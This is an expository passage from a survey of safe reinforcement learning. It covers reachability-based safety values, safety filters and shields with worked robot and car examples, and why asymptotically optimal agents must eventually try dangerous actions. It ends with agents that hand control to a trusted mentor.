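The simplest approach is to train one policy for the task and another for safety, and to switch to the safe one when the safety value gets too low. This is a form of safety filter, and the task policy can remain an ordinary reward maximiser.

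A second approach makes the safety value a constraint on a single policy. Ganai and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Yu and colleagues that maximises the return from states in the viability kernel while requiring that the policy never lead from them to a violation. From states outside the kernel, it minimises the worst violation. The engineer no longer has to choose a cost budget, and a good average cannot hide a dangerous starting state. However, the algorithm must learn the kernel and the policy at the same time, and it uses a separate multiplier for each state, as ALaM does.

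A 2023 method by So and Fan, also in Ganai and colleagues' survey, turns the task into another margin. Suppose the hospital robot has a time budget of z seconds. Its score is the lower of two numbers, its worst safety margin and the time it has left on arrival:

V(s, z) = max over policies of min{ worst safety margin, z − time taken }

If every safe route takes at least 23 seconds, the value is negative for z = 20, because the robot must either arrive late or violate a limit. For z = 25 it can be positive. The method looks for the smallest budget at which the value is not negative, which gives the fastest safe trip. Arriving early cannot make up for a collision, because the score is the lower of the two numbers, not their sum. As with a cost budget for each run, the agent has to track how much of the budget is left. So and Fan used the method to keep a simulated F-16 fighter, with 17 state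 variables, from hitting the ground.

### Capping the reward at the safety value

Rao and colleagues combine safety and reward in one equation. Leaving out disturbances and chance, the value of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{ r, g } + γ min{ r + max_a′ Q(s′, a′), Y(s, a) }

where r is the reward and Y is the safety value of the current policy after this action. The agent can count on future reward only up to the level of Y. If the policy will lead to failure, Y is negative, and no amount of reward can make the second minimum positive.

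Rewards and margins have different units, so Rao and colleagues multiply the margin by a scale factor K. Suppose a robot can choose between three routes:

| Route | Future reward | Worst margin | Capped value, K = 1 | Capped value, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a wall | 100 | 0.2 m | 0.2 | 100 |
| Wide detour | 60 | 0.5 m | 0.5 | 60 |
| Through an obstacle | 110 | −0.1 m | −0.1 | −100 |

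With K = 1, the cap is so low that the robot takes the detour, although the route close to the wall is also safe and earns more. With K = 1,000, the cap is above the reward on both safe routes, so the robot takes the one that earns more. It avoids the route through the obstacle in both cases.

For rewards between 0 and R_max, the proof that the agent reaches the highest possible safe reward requires K to be at least

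(2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) m)

where m is the lowest safety value, before scaling, among the safe policies that the algorithm may learn. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If some safe policies come arbitrarily close to the limit, m is zero and no finite K is enough for this theorem, although a second theorem covers that case as K grows. Like a failure penalty, K must be large compared with the total reward at stake, and a large K can make training numerically unstable. In practice, Rao and colleagues recommend tuning it to be as high as possible.

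Convergence is harder to prove than for an ordinary discounted problem. The Q update is a contraction when the safety value is held fixed, and so is the safety update for a fixed policy. But the policy depends on Q, and a tiny change in Q can switch the robot to a different route with a very different safety value. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value much faster than Q, so that it tracks the current policy. For finite tables of values, they prove that learning converges to a policy that earns the most reward among safe policies.

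The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Learning must end up close to a set of values that already produce safe behaviour, and the safety value Y must be clearly negative for every action that could take the robot out of the viability kernel. Because Y comes from Fisac and colleagues' discounted equation, the second condition holds only if the distortion from discounting is absent. The doomed car at γ = 0.8 would violate this condition because its value is +0.8.

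### What a neural network loses

Most of these proofs apply to exact updates, but a robot with many state variables needs a neural network to estimate the value. After each update, the network is fitted to new targets, and this fitting can increase the difference between two sets of estimates even if the exact update reduces it. El-Hajj and colleagues state that convergence remains unproved for their method with a network. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their strict safety guarantee no longer holds with a network.

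Errors also may not cancel out, because the equations take the maximum over actions, which favours actions whose values the network has overestimated. Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true safety value of −0.1, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates then averages about +0.21, so the state will usually look safe even though failure is unavoidable.

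Chen, Li and colleagues compared λ-reachability with one-step discounted learning on simulated humanoids, measuring how many of the states that preceded a failure each method wrongly classed as safe. One-step learning misclassified 49 per cent of these states on flat ground and 60 per cent on rough ground, while λ-reachability with λ = 0.99 misclassified 0.2 and 6.5 per cent. Most of the improvement probably came from faster learning, since the one-step method still did little better than chance on flat ground after its γ had risen to 0.99.

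Feng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated drone that had to fly through a gate without breaking its speed limits. An earlier reinforcement learning method, ISAACS, classed 68 per cent of randomly chosen starting states as safe, but its policy succeeded from none of them. The new method classed only 3.7 per cent as safe, largely because gravity makes a violation unavoidable from most random starts. Its policy succeeded from 4.8 per cent, so the value function was somewhat conservative.

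They then used further simulated runs to check the learned safe set. For a region covering 3.65 per cent of all states, they could certify with near certainty that at most 1 per cent of runs starting there would fail. The check does not depend on whether training converged, so it restores some of the assurance lost by using the network. But the certified rate is an average over the region, so the region can still contain individual starting states that always lead to failure.

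## Leaving the objective alone and filtering the actions

A *safety filter* is a second program between the agent and the motors that checks each proposed action and replaces those that would lead towards failure. Unlike penalties, budgets and capped rewards, it does not change what the agent maximises, so the agent can be an ordinary reward maximiser.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for this separation. If one policy serves both aims, an update that raises the return can undo one that improved safety, and vice versa. With a filter, the engineer trains the task policy and the filter separately. The engineer can also reuse the filter for any number of tasks, as long as the machine and its failure set stay the same.

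### One control step

A car travels at 10 m/s, 10.5 metres from a wall, and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². Its task policy, trained only for speed, proposes full throttle. Fifty times a second, the filter does the following:

1. It predicts the state one step later. Here the car would be 10.30 metres from the wall at 10.1 m/s.
2. It checks whether that state is in the viability kernel. The car would need 10.20 metres to stop, so it is.
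3. It passes the action on unchanged, or substitutes another if the check fails.

At the next step the policy proposes full throttle again. That would put the car 10.10 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 10.40 metres, so the filter steps in. Some filters switch to a fallback policy, which here means full braking. Others choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which here means braking at about 2.6 m/s². This second kind disturbs the task less at each step but has to solve a small optimisation problem every time.

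### How the filter knows what is safe

A *shield*, in the original sense, works on a finite model. For the toy spaceship with five states, an algorithm first marks state 5, the crash, as unsafe. It then marks state 4, because every action there leads to state 5. It continues until no unmarked state has only actions that lead to unsafe states, and the shield then forbids every action that can lead to an unsafe state. A robot with continuous position and speed first needs a coarser, finite model, and the safety guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

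A *control barrier function* h is positive inside a set of safe states, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

(rate of change of h) + k·h ≥ 0

so h may fall quickly far from the edge but not at all on it. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, h is 2. With k = 1 per second, the car must already brake at 4 m/s² or more, while k = 10 still allows full throttle. A small k makes the approach smoother but forbids many actions that are perfectly safe. For many machines the condition is linear in the action, so a computer finds the nearest permitted action quickly. Finding a valid h for a complicated machine is much harder.

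A *predictive filter* simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre. It permits the action if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill where nothing else moves. It does not need the kernel in advance, but it needs an accurate model. It also rejects any action from which its fallback cannot recover, even if a better manoeuvre could.

A *reachability filter* permits an action if the safety value stays at zero or above. The safety value is the smallest future safety margin under the safest policy. If the value is exact, the filter permits every safe action, but for complicated machines the value is usually a neural network's estimate.

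### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the end

Engineers have often assumed that a filter must hold the agent back. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter does not lower the return the agent can finally reach. They count an action as safe only if every state it can lead to lies in the kernel. A filter is perfect if it meets two conditions:

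- Whatever the agent proposes, the action that comes out is safe.
- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that such a filter exists and does not change over time, that every training run starts in the kernel, that the machine's dynamics are constant, and that rewards are bounded. Under these assumptions, no run leaves the kernel during training, whichever learning algorithm the engineer uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted problems also converges in the filtered environment. If a policy's return in that environment is within ε of the best possible, then running the policy through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

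The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so each action has the same transitions and reward as its filtered version. Because the filter does not change, the combined system is still a Markov decision process with bounded rewards, and its only states are those in the kernel. The first two claims follow almost immediately.

For the third, Oh and colleagues compare the Bellman equation for the filtered environment, which takes the highest value over all actions the agent can propose, with the one for the original problem, which takes the highest value over the safe actions only. The two highest values are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The two problems therefore have the same Bellman equation, and the discount ensures that it has only one solution.

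Suppose a robot can pass close to a wall for 100 points, take a detour for 60, or drive through an obstacle for 110. If the filter replaces the obstacle route with the detour, the three proposals earn 100, 60 and 60. If it uses the wall route instead, they earn 100, 60 and 100. The best return is 100 either way, so the theorem does not depend on how the filter chooses replacements.

Safety here means a failure probability of exactly zero. If gusts of wind have no upper limit, the kernel may be empty, and the theorem then provides no guarantee. The convergence claim also depends on the usual exploration conditions. A filter lets the agent propose full throttle beside a wall as often as the algorithm requires, but it does not restore access to states that the agent can no longer reach.

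The filter must also stay on after training. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated drone that trained with a filter while following a path designed to leave the safe area. When the researchers removed the filter afterwards, no run was safe.

### Two filters on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the theory in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Their robot, Car, has two independently driven wheels. In the Goal task, it drives to a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and must stay inside the wall. They ran each method with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

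Both filters used a fallback policy that Oh and colleagues had trained beforehand. The value-based filter relied on a network's estimate of the safety value. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. A stationary car is safe because the obstacles do not move, so this filter permitted the action only if the car came almost to a standstill in the simulation.

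The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task with any seed. The value-based filter had some because its network was not exact, but it had fewer than the two methods without a filter, Constrained Policy Optimization and SAC with runs that ended at the first violation. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much as the policies from those two methods. On Circle, the rollout-based filter also led to faster learning and a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because it kept the car from wasting experience on crashes into the wall. The effect was smaller on Goal, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles.

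The count of zero covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy and its value network had already trained for two million steps without a filter. For the value-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried a range of safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, and the rollout-based one can reject safe actions. The experiment therefore supports the more practical claim that a good approximate filter need not reduce the return, but only on two tasks where the car can always stop.

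### Learning through a filter

The theorem concerns what the agent learns in the limit, and Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. A filter can slow learning by hiding the difference between bad proposals. In the car's second step, the filter turns every proposal from gentle braking to full throttle into braking at 2.6 m/s². These proposals all earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell which way to change its proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

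They compare two places for a filter that replaces each proposed action with the closest safe one. The filter can be part of the environment, as in the separation theorem, or the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm computes how changing the proposal would change the executed action. They prove that the best attainable values are the same under mild assumptions. In the second arrangement, however, some changes to the proposal have a computed effect of exactly zero. Aliasing, where different proposals lead to the same executed action, also did more harm in this arrangement in their experiments. With suitable corrections, the second arrangement could match or beat the first in a range of tasks.

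A common correction is to subtract a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed action and the executed one. This puts a safety term back into the reward, but the term is harmless if the filter is perfect, because the best safe policy can propose safe actions directly and never incurs the penalty. Unlike a penalty for failure, this one needs no minimum size, because the filter keeps the robot safe.

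Adding a filter only after training is simpler, but the policy may then keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. In the drone experiment, a filter added after training kept every run safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than when the policy had trained with it. In the Circle task, Zhang, Singh and colleagues found that the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when their task policy did not train through the filter.

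Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the separation theorem to games between two robots in *Turning Safety into Competence*. With perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. They tested this on simulated four-legged robots that try to cross each other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Adding the filter after training to four standard methods raised their share of safe games by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. None of the four won more than 54 per cent of its games, while policies trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent. In an attack-and-defence version, adding the filter to one standard method cut its win rate from 68 to 46 per cent and made it no safer.

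### When some risk has to be allowed

A filter that forbids every action with any chance of failure may forbid nearly everything. A filter can instead allow a small total probability of failure, but then the result for perfect filters no longer holds in general. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no filter can both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy alone.

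In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can act safely or take an action that always fails. The limit on failure is 50 per cent, so a policy may take the fatal action in one room but not in both. If the agent proposes the fatal action in the first room and the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with a policy that would have acted safely in the second room. If the shield allows the action, it must block the fatal action in the second room to stay within the limit, even for a policy that would have acted safely in the first. The right decision in one room therefore depends on what the agent would have done in the other.

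A shield based on the best case for the other room never blocks a safe policy but can let an unsafe one through. A shield based on the worst case enforces the limit, but in experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. Heck and colleagues compromise by committing some of the risk allowance in advance, for instance by permitting the fatal action only in the first room. Their shield starts strict and uses recorded runs to add permissions, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It can add them only between runs, because a shield that changes during a run can permit an unsafe policy even if each version is safe.

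Many practical shields check only future risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that permits an action if the agent can then keep the chance of a violation over the next few steps below a threshold. To run faster, it ignores the risk the agent has already taken. The agent can therefore reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield then permits only actions that are about as safe as the safest one.

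Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the agent itself divide up the risk. They add a *safety level* to the state, which is the highest probability of failure still allowed from there. With each action, the agent also chooses the safety level for every state that might follow, under two rules:

- The average of the new levels, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current level.
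- No level may be below the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from that state.

In Haviv's counterexample, the second rule requires the agent to assign 20 per cent to the branch with the unavoidable risk, and the first rule leaves at most 5 per cent for the other branch. The agent's state then includes that 5 per cent, so the riskier action is no longer available. In the example with two rooms, the agent can assign 100 per cent to one room and 0 per cent to the other before it knows which one it will enter.

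This shield avoids the impossibility result because it requires the agent to declare its allowances in advance as well as choose an action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy based on the current state and safety level keeps the undiscounted probability of failure within the limit. If the lowest failure probabilities are exact, the best such policy also achieves as high a return as any policy that respects the limit. If they are slightly cautious estimates, its return approaches that optimum as the estimates improve, provided some policy has a failure probability strictly below the limit.

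They tested the shield with PPO on a data-streaming task, four grid tasks and a version of Pac-Man. The shield kept to the limit throughout training on every task. Learning was usually a little slower than without a shield, and much slower on two bridge-crossing tasks where the direct route was too dangerous. In Pac-Man, the limit was a 1 per cent chance of meeting the ghost in a run of up to 1,000 steps. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or 500 full runs, so the guarantee would have allowed about five meetings.

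The shield needs a model of how actions affect safety, but not of how they affect reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could therefore leave the coins out of their Pac-Man model, though it still had more than 100,000 states. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned estimate of risk. If the estimate is wrong by at most Δ, the expected discounted cost can exceed its budget by up to 2Δ + Δ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 can push the cost as much as 0.102 over budget, which is more than the whole budget in many applications. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) also work without a complete model. Their method learns to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, and they report considerably safer training than with a shield that checks single steps.

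### The cost of an over-cautious filter

Building a perfect filter requires knowing the whole viability kernel. If an engineer can certify only part of it, the filter is safe but too strict, and the agent loses any reward it could have earned in the rest.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* addresses this with a method called PS2-RL, which enlarges the certified part in four steps:

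1. The engineer certifies a small set of states around a resting point, such as hovering, together with a simple controller that keeps the machine there.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a backup policy to reach this set as quickly as possible without failing.
3. At each control step, the filter simulates the backup policy. A state counts as safe if the simulated run reaches the small set in time and breaks no limit on the way.
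4. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps such a backup available, and the task policy trains through this correction.

The backup policy needs no certificate. If it is learned poorly, fewer simulated runs reach the small set and the filter accepts fewer states, but those states are still safe.

The researchers compared several filters on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle is supposed to follow a winding path that leaves its lane. In the other, a drone described by ten variables is supposed to fly a vertical loop that passes above a height limit. The table shows the average tracking error, which no safe policy can bring to zero because both paths go outside the safety limits.

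| Filter | Vehicle, sideways error | Drone, position error | Safe runs, vehicle / drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 1.75 m | 3.71 m | 100% / 100% |
| Predictive shield | 0.68 m | 1.99 m | 97.8% / 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m | 1.34 m | 100% / 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 0.59 m | 100% / 100% |

The error varied more than sixfold among the filters that kept every drone run safe. The learned backup could recover from 84 per cent of the states relevant to the drone's task and the hand-designed one from 60 per cent, with the largest difference just below the height limit. This is consistent with the separation theorem, which guarantees the full return only for a filter that permits every safe action. The corresponding theorem for PS2-RL guarantees the best return among policies that the particular backup can certify.

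The method needs little computation. Training for the drone took about 13 hours on one graphics processor. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available at fifty decisions a second. Adding two side walls nearly tripled the number of conditions to check but raised the decision time by about a third. The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows the machine's dynamics, that those dynamics are deterministic, and that each run starts in the certified set.

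### Filters without a model

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) develop a safety filter that doesn't require a model but can still be certified. They give it the form of a predictive filter, a quadratic optimisation problem, and learn its parameters from experience. This form is simple enough for them to certify that the learned filter keeps the system safe from then on.

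For larger robots, the learned filters usually have no safety certificate. Wu and colleagues trained theirs against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. Their policies still broke a safety rule in 10 per cent of the symmetric games and 12 per cent of the attack-and-defence games, although the theorem guarantees no violations when the filter is perfect.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained a filter called FAITH for a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without touching a protected area. The filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.4 to 99.95 per cent, leaving about two unsafe runs out of 4,096, and the robot kept 97 per cent of its return. A filter based on a simplified model of the robot was equally safe at its strictest settings but achieved a lower return. Because FAITH learns its safety value with a discount, it can classify a state as safe when failure is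 already unavoidable, and its designers claim no formal guarantee.

They also had to decide what the filter should do when no action is safe, a case that the definition of a perfect filter leaves out. Their filter is a network that minimises

(change to the proposed action)² + λ · (predicted violation)

If a safe action exists and λ is large, the network learns to choose one close to the proposal. If none exists, it chooses an action that keeps the worst predicted violation low. When the researchers pushed the humanoid hard towards the protected area, it learned to give up its balance and fall the other way. It stayed out of the area in 85 per cent of these runs, compared with 22 per cent without the filter, but its return was about a third lower.

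The agent's reward contains no weight for keeping out of the protected area, but the filter's training objective contains one, λ, which has to be large enough to keep the agent safe. In a simple simulated system whose highest rewards lay outside the safety limits, every run was safe at the standard maximum value of λ, but almost none were at a quarter of that value. In the Circle task, doubling the standard value kept every run safe and reduced the average return by about 7 per cent.

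## The case that eventual optimality is itself the danger

A safety filter works only if somebody already knows, or can work out from a model, which states lead to failure. An agent without that knowledge has to learn what its actions do, and the usual guarantee is that it will eventually act optimally. Some theorists argue that this guarantee makes agents unsafe when mistakes are irreversible, because an agent that is certain to become optimal in the limit has to keep testing dangerous actions. They therefore want engineers to aim for a weaker guarantee.

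### What optimality in the limit requires

The argument concerns agents that act in very general environments. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each observation and reward can depend on the entire history, and nobody restarts the agent after a disaster. The only restriction on the environment is that a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision.

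Lattimore and Hutter define asymptotic optimality by the gap between the best return still attainable and the agent's own expected return. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero under the same conditions. The theory rescales returns so that a value of 1 means the maximum reward on every future step.

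Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions that pay a point with probability 2/3 and 1/3. The strong definition requires the probability of choosing the worse action to go to zero. The weak one requires only that the share of steps spent on it go to zero, so the agent could still choose it deliberately at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Both definitions measure the gap from wherever the agent is now, so a robot that has fallen down a stairwell and broken counts as optimal. *Regret* includes the past, because it is the total reward the best policy would have earned from the start minus the total the agent earned. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps (*sublinear* regret), so that the average loss per step approaches zero.

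Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a standard example in which no agent can guarantee low regret. In one environment, action A leads to a reward of 1 forever and action B to 0 forever. In another, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent tries first, its regret after m steps is m in one of the two environments, and choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of m/2 in both. Yet all these agents are asymptotically optimal, because nothing they do after the first step affects their reward.

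### Assuming that every mistake is reversible

Theorists often avoid this problem by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues point out that such an environment contains no real danger, because the agent can recover from anything.

Leike uses a related condition called *recoverability*. Suppose one agent has followed the best policy from the start, and another has followed the worst policy for t steps and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected future reward shrinks to zero as t grows. In such an environment, and under some mild conditions on the discounting, an agent that becomes optimal in the limit, on average over runs, also has sublinear regret, which is a guarantee about its whole record and not only its future.

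With a fixed discount factor, recoverability is a very strong condition. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 needs 500 steps to get up after a fall. Everything after the recovery carries only 0.66 per cent of the total weight, so a fall wipes out almost all the value the robot can still expect, however late the fall happens. The environment is therefore not recoverable in Leike's sense, even though the robot always gets up again. Leike shows that the condition is much easier to meet if the effective horizon grows over time.

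### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues study what happens to an asymptotically optimal agent when some mistakes are final. Their main tool, the "Try Everything" lemma, covers any situation a program can recognise and any plan a program can specify. If the situation keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out the plan from there infinitely often, with probability 1. For the hospital robot, the situation might be "at the top of the stairs" and the plan "drive forward".

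The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot returns to the stairs forever but never drives off the top step.

1. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the robot drives off the step, and then pays the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, so it belongs to the class.
2. Because the robot never drives off, its experience is the same in both environments, and so is its behaviour.
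3. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available at every visit to the stairs. The value the robot actually gets stays below 1 by a fixed margin.
4. The gap therefore reappears at every visit, and the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal in the second environment.

By the same reasoning, the robot cannot stop after any finite number of attempts, and induction extends the result from single actions to plans of any length.

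The third step relies on the "No Heaven" assumption that no course of action in the true environment brings the value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not on nearly every step. An agent that found and recognised such a heaven could stop exploring without losing anything.

The theorem follows from the lemma. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan of limited length would bring the event about with probability at least ε, for some fixed ε > 0. The agent carries out this plan infinitely often, so the chance that the event has not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1−ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005 per cent after 10,000. So with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

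One such event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any definition. They call the agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible, reasoning that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer do anything that would destroy it.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that keep taking up a positive share of the agent's time. If the robot came to the stairs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, weak asymptotic optimality would not force it to drive off them. The three best-known asymptotically optimal agents (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) try everything, even if the No Heaven assumption is false. Thompson sampling, for example, repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts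 for a while as if that environment were real. As long as it gives some probability to an environment in which driving down the stairs yields high reward, it will eventually act as if that environment were real.

Leike notes that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore infinitely often, each time for an entire effective horizon. By the stricter definition of the horizon, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, each exploration lasts 459 steps, or about nine seconds of driving.

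In 2016, Leike described the dilemma that an agent either gets caught in a *trap*, a part of the environment it cannot leave, or is not asymptotically optimal. He credits this formulation to the philosopher Toby Ord. An asymptotically optimal agent has to enter every trap, Leike explains, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. He nevertheless concluded that asymptotic optimality was the only standard left for general environments that was nontrivial, attainable and independent of the agent's prior beliefs. Cohen and colleagues start from much the same facts but reject asymptotic optimality as a goal.

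### An agent that sensibly stops exploring

A Bayesian agent gives up the guarantee of eventual optimality. It assigns a prior probability to each environment it considers possible, updates these probabilities as it learns, and maximises its expected reward. Cohen and colleagues show with a small example why such an agent eventually stops exploring.

The agent has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives no reward before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i, counting from 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

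At step 0, the second action has a one-in-four chance of paying already. Always choosing the first action is worth 0.5. If the agent tries the second action once and goes back to the first if it fails, it can expect

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so it should try. Now suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that the action never pays rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most

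(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the 0.5 it can get by staying with the first action. The agent never tries again. By the same arithmetic, a failure at any step from 9 onwards is enough to end its exploration.

If the second action starts to give reward at step 500, this agent will forever get half the reward it could have had. Leike reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that every Bayesian agent has this weakness if the class of environments is broad enough. Orseau calls it the "good enough effect". Cohen and colleagues consider the agent's behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

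In the discussion below a forum post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader suggested Bayes-optimality to Cohen as a replacement goal. Cohen replied that one can say little in general about how much a Bayesian agent will explore, because that depends on the prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. As an extreme case, Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior that can keep the agent from ever exploring. A different prior could just as well send it down the stairs. Bayes-optimality is therefore no evidence that a robot is safe unless the engineer can also defend the prior.

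### Letting a mentor do the exploring

In the post, Cohen advises against letting the agent explore at all, and suggests having a person or some other trusted party explore instead. Cohen and colleagues apply this idea in an agent called Mentee. It usually maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs, but at some steps it hands control to a mentor. The mentor need not be an expert, but the engineer must trust them not to cause a disaster.

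The difficult part is deciding when to hand over. Mentee has beliefs about the environment and about the mentor's policy. For a burst of m steps under the mentor, it estimates the information gain V_m, which is how far it expects those beliefs to move, measured by KL divergence. The probability of handing over at a given step is

β = Σ_m Σ_k [1/(m²(m+1))] · min{1, (η/m) V_(m,k)}

Here m runs over all burst lengths, k runs from 0 to m−1, and V_(m,k) is the estimate that Mentee made k steps ago. Including the recent estimates makes a burst more likely to finish once it has started. The constant η determines how readily Mentee asks, and the weights add up to 1, so β is never more than 1.

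Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If β, the probability of deferring to the mentor, exceeded some fixed positive level infinitely often, Mentee would gain an infinite amount, so β must go to zero. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position, and it may earn more.

The experiment used a grid of 100 cells with walls, traps that gave a reward of −30 forever, and dispensers that gave one point with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's average reward over 20 runs was higher than the mentor's and higher than that of Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps.

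This works even if the mentor cannot recognise danger. Other methods rely on an overseer to block bad actions, which Cohen and colleagues prefer when the overseer can spot all of them. But people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to identify them as dangerous.

Mentee explores safely, but when it acts on its own beliefs it can still generalise wrongly and enter a trap. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this by making the agent pessimistic about anything new. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. Suppose L is 1,000 and familiar behaviour earns 0.9 points per step. An untried scheme that promises 1 point per step, with a 1 per cent chance of −1,000, has an expected value of about −9. The agent therefore avoids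 it, even though it never actually receives the −1,000. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if a short enough program can recognise an event, the reward-maximising part of the agent will not cause that event before a mentor has. If no mentor ever drives down the stairs, and a short enough program can detect the fall, the agent will not do it either. They also prove that the agent comes to match its best mentor on almost all steps. However, the theory assumes an ideal Bayesian agent whose prior no computer can calculate exactly, and it needs mentors to be in control for much of the time. The schedule in the proof starts a mentor's turn with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and the turn lasts ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps. At γ = 0.99, mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million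 steps, or five and a half hours at fifty decisions a second. After a billion steps, or 231 days, they would be in control about a quarter of the time.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Mentee's objective is still a discounted sum of rewards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum with a product. Let μ_t be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided it so far. Its chance of surviving a run of T steps is then

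μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The steps need not be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account. This is run-level safety turned into an objective, measured while the agent is still learning.

When the objective is a product, sublinear regret is not enough. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1/√T at every step. For T = 10,000, that is 1 per cent per step. The losses add up to 100, an average of 0.01 per step, and this average goes to zero as T grows. But the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to go to zero as the planned length of the run increases.

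The agent never observes μ_t, because in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows the action the mentor's policy takes in the current situation. The number of questions must grow sublinearly in T, so that the agent needs supervision less and less often.

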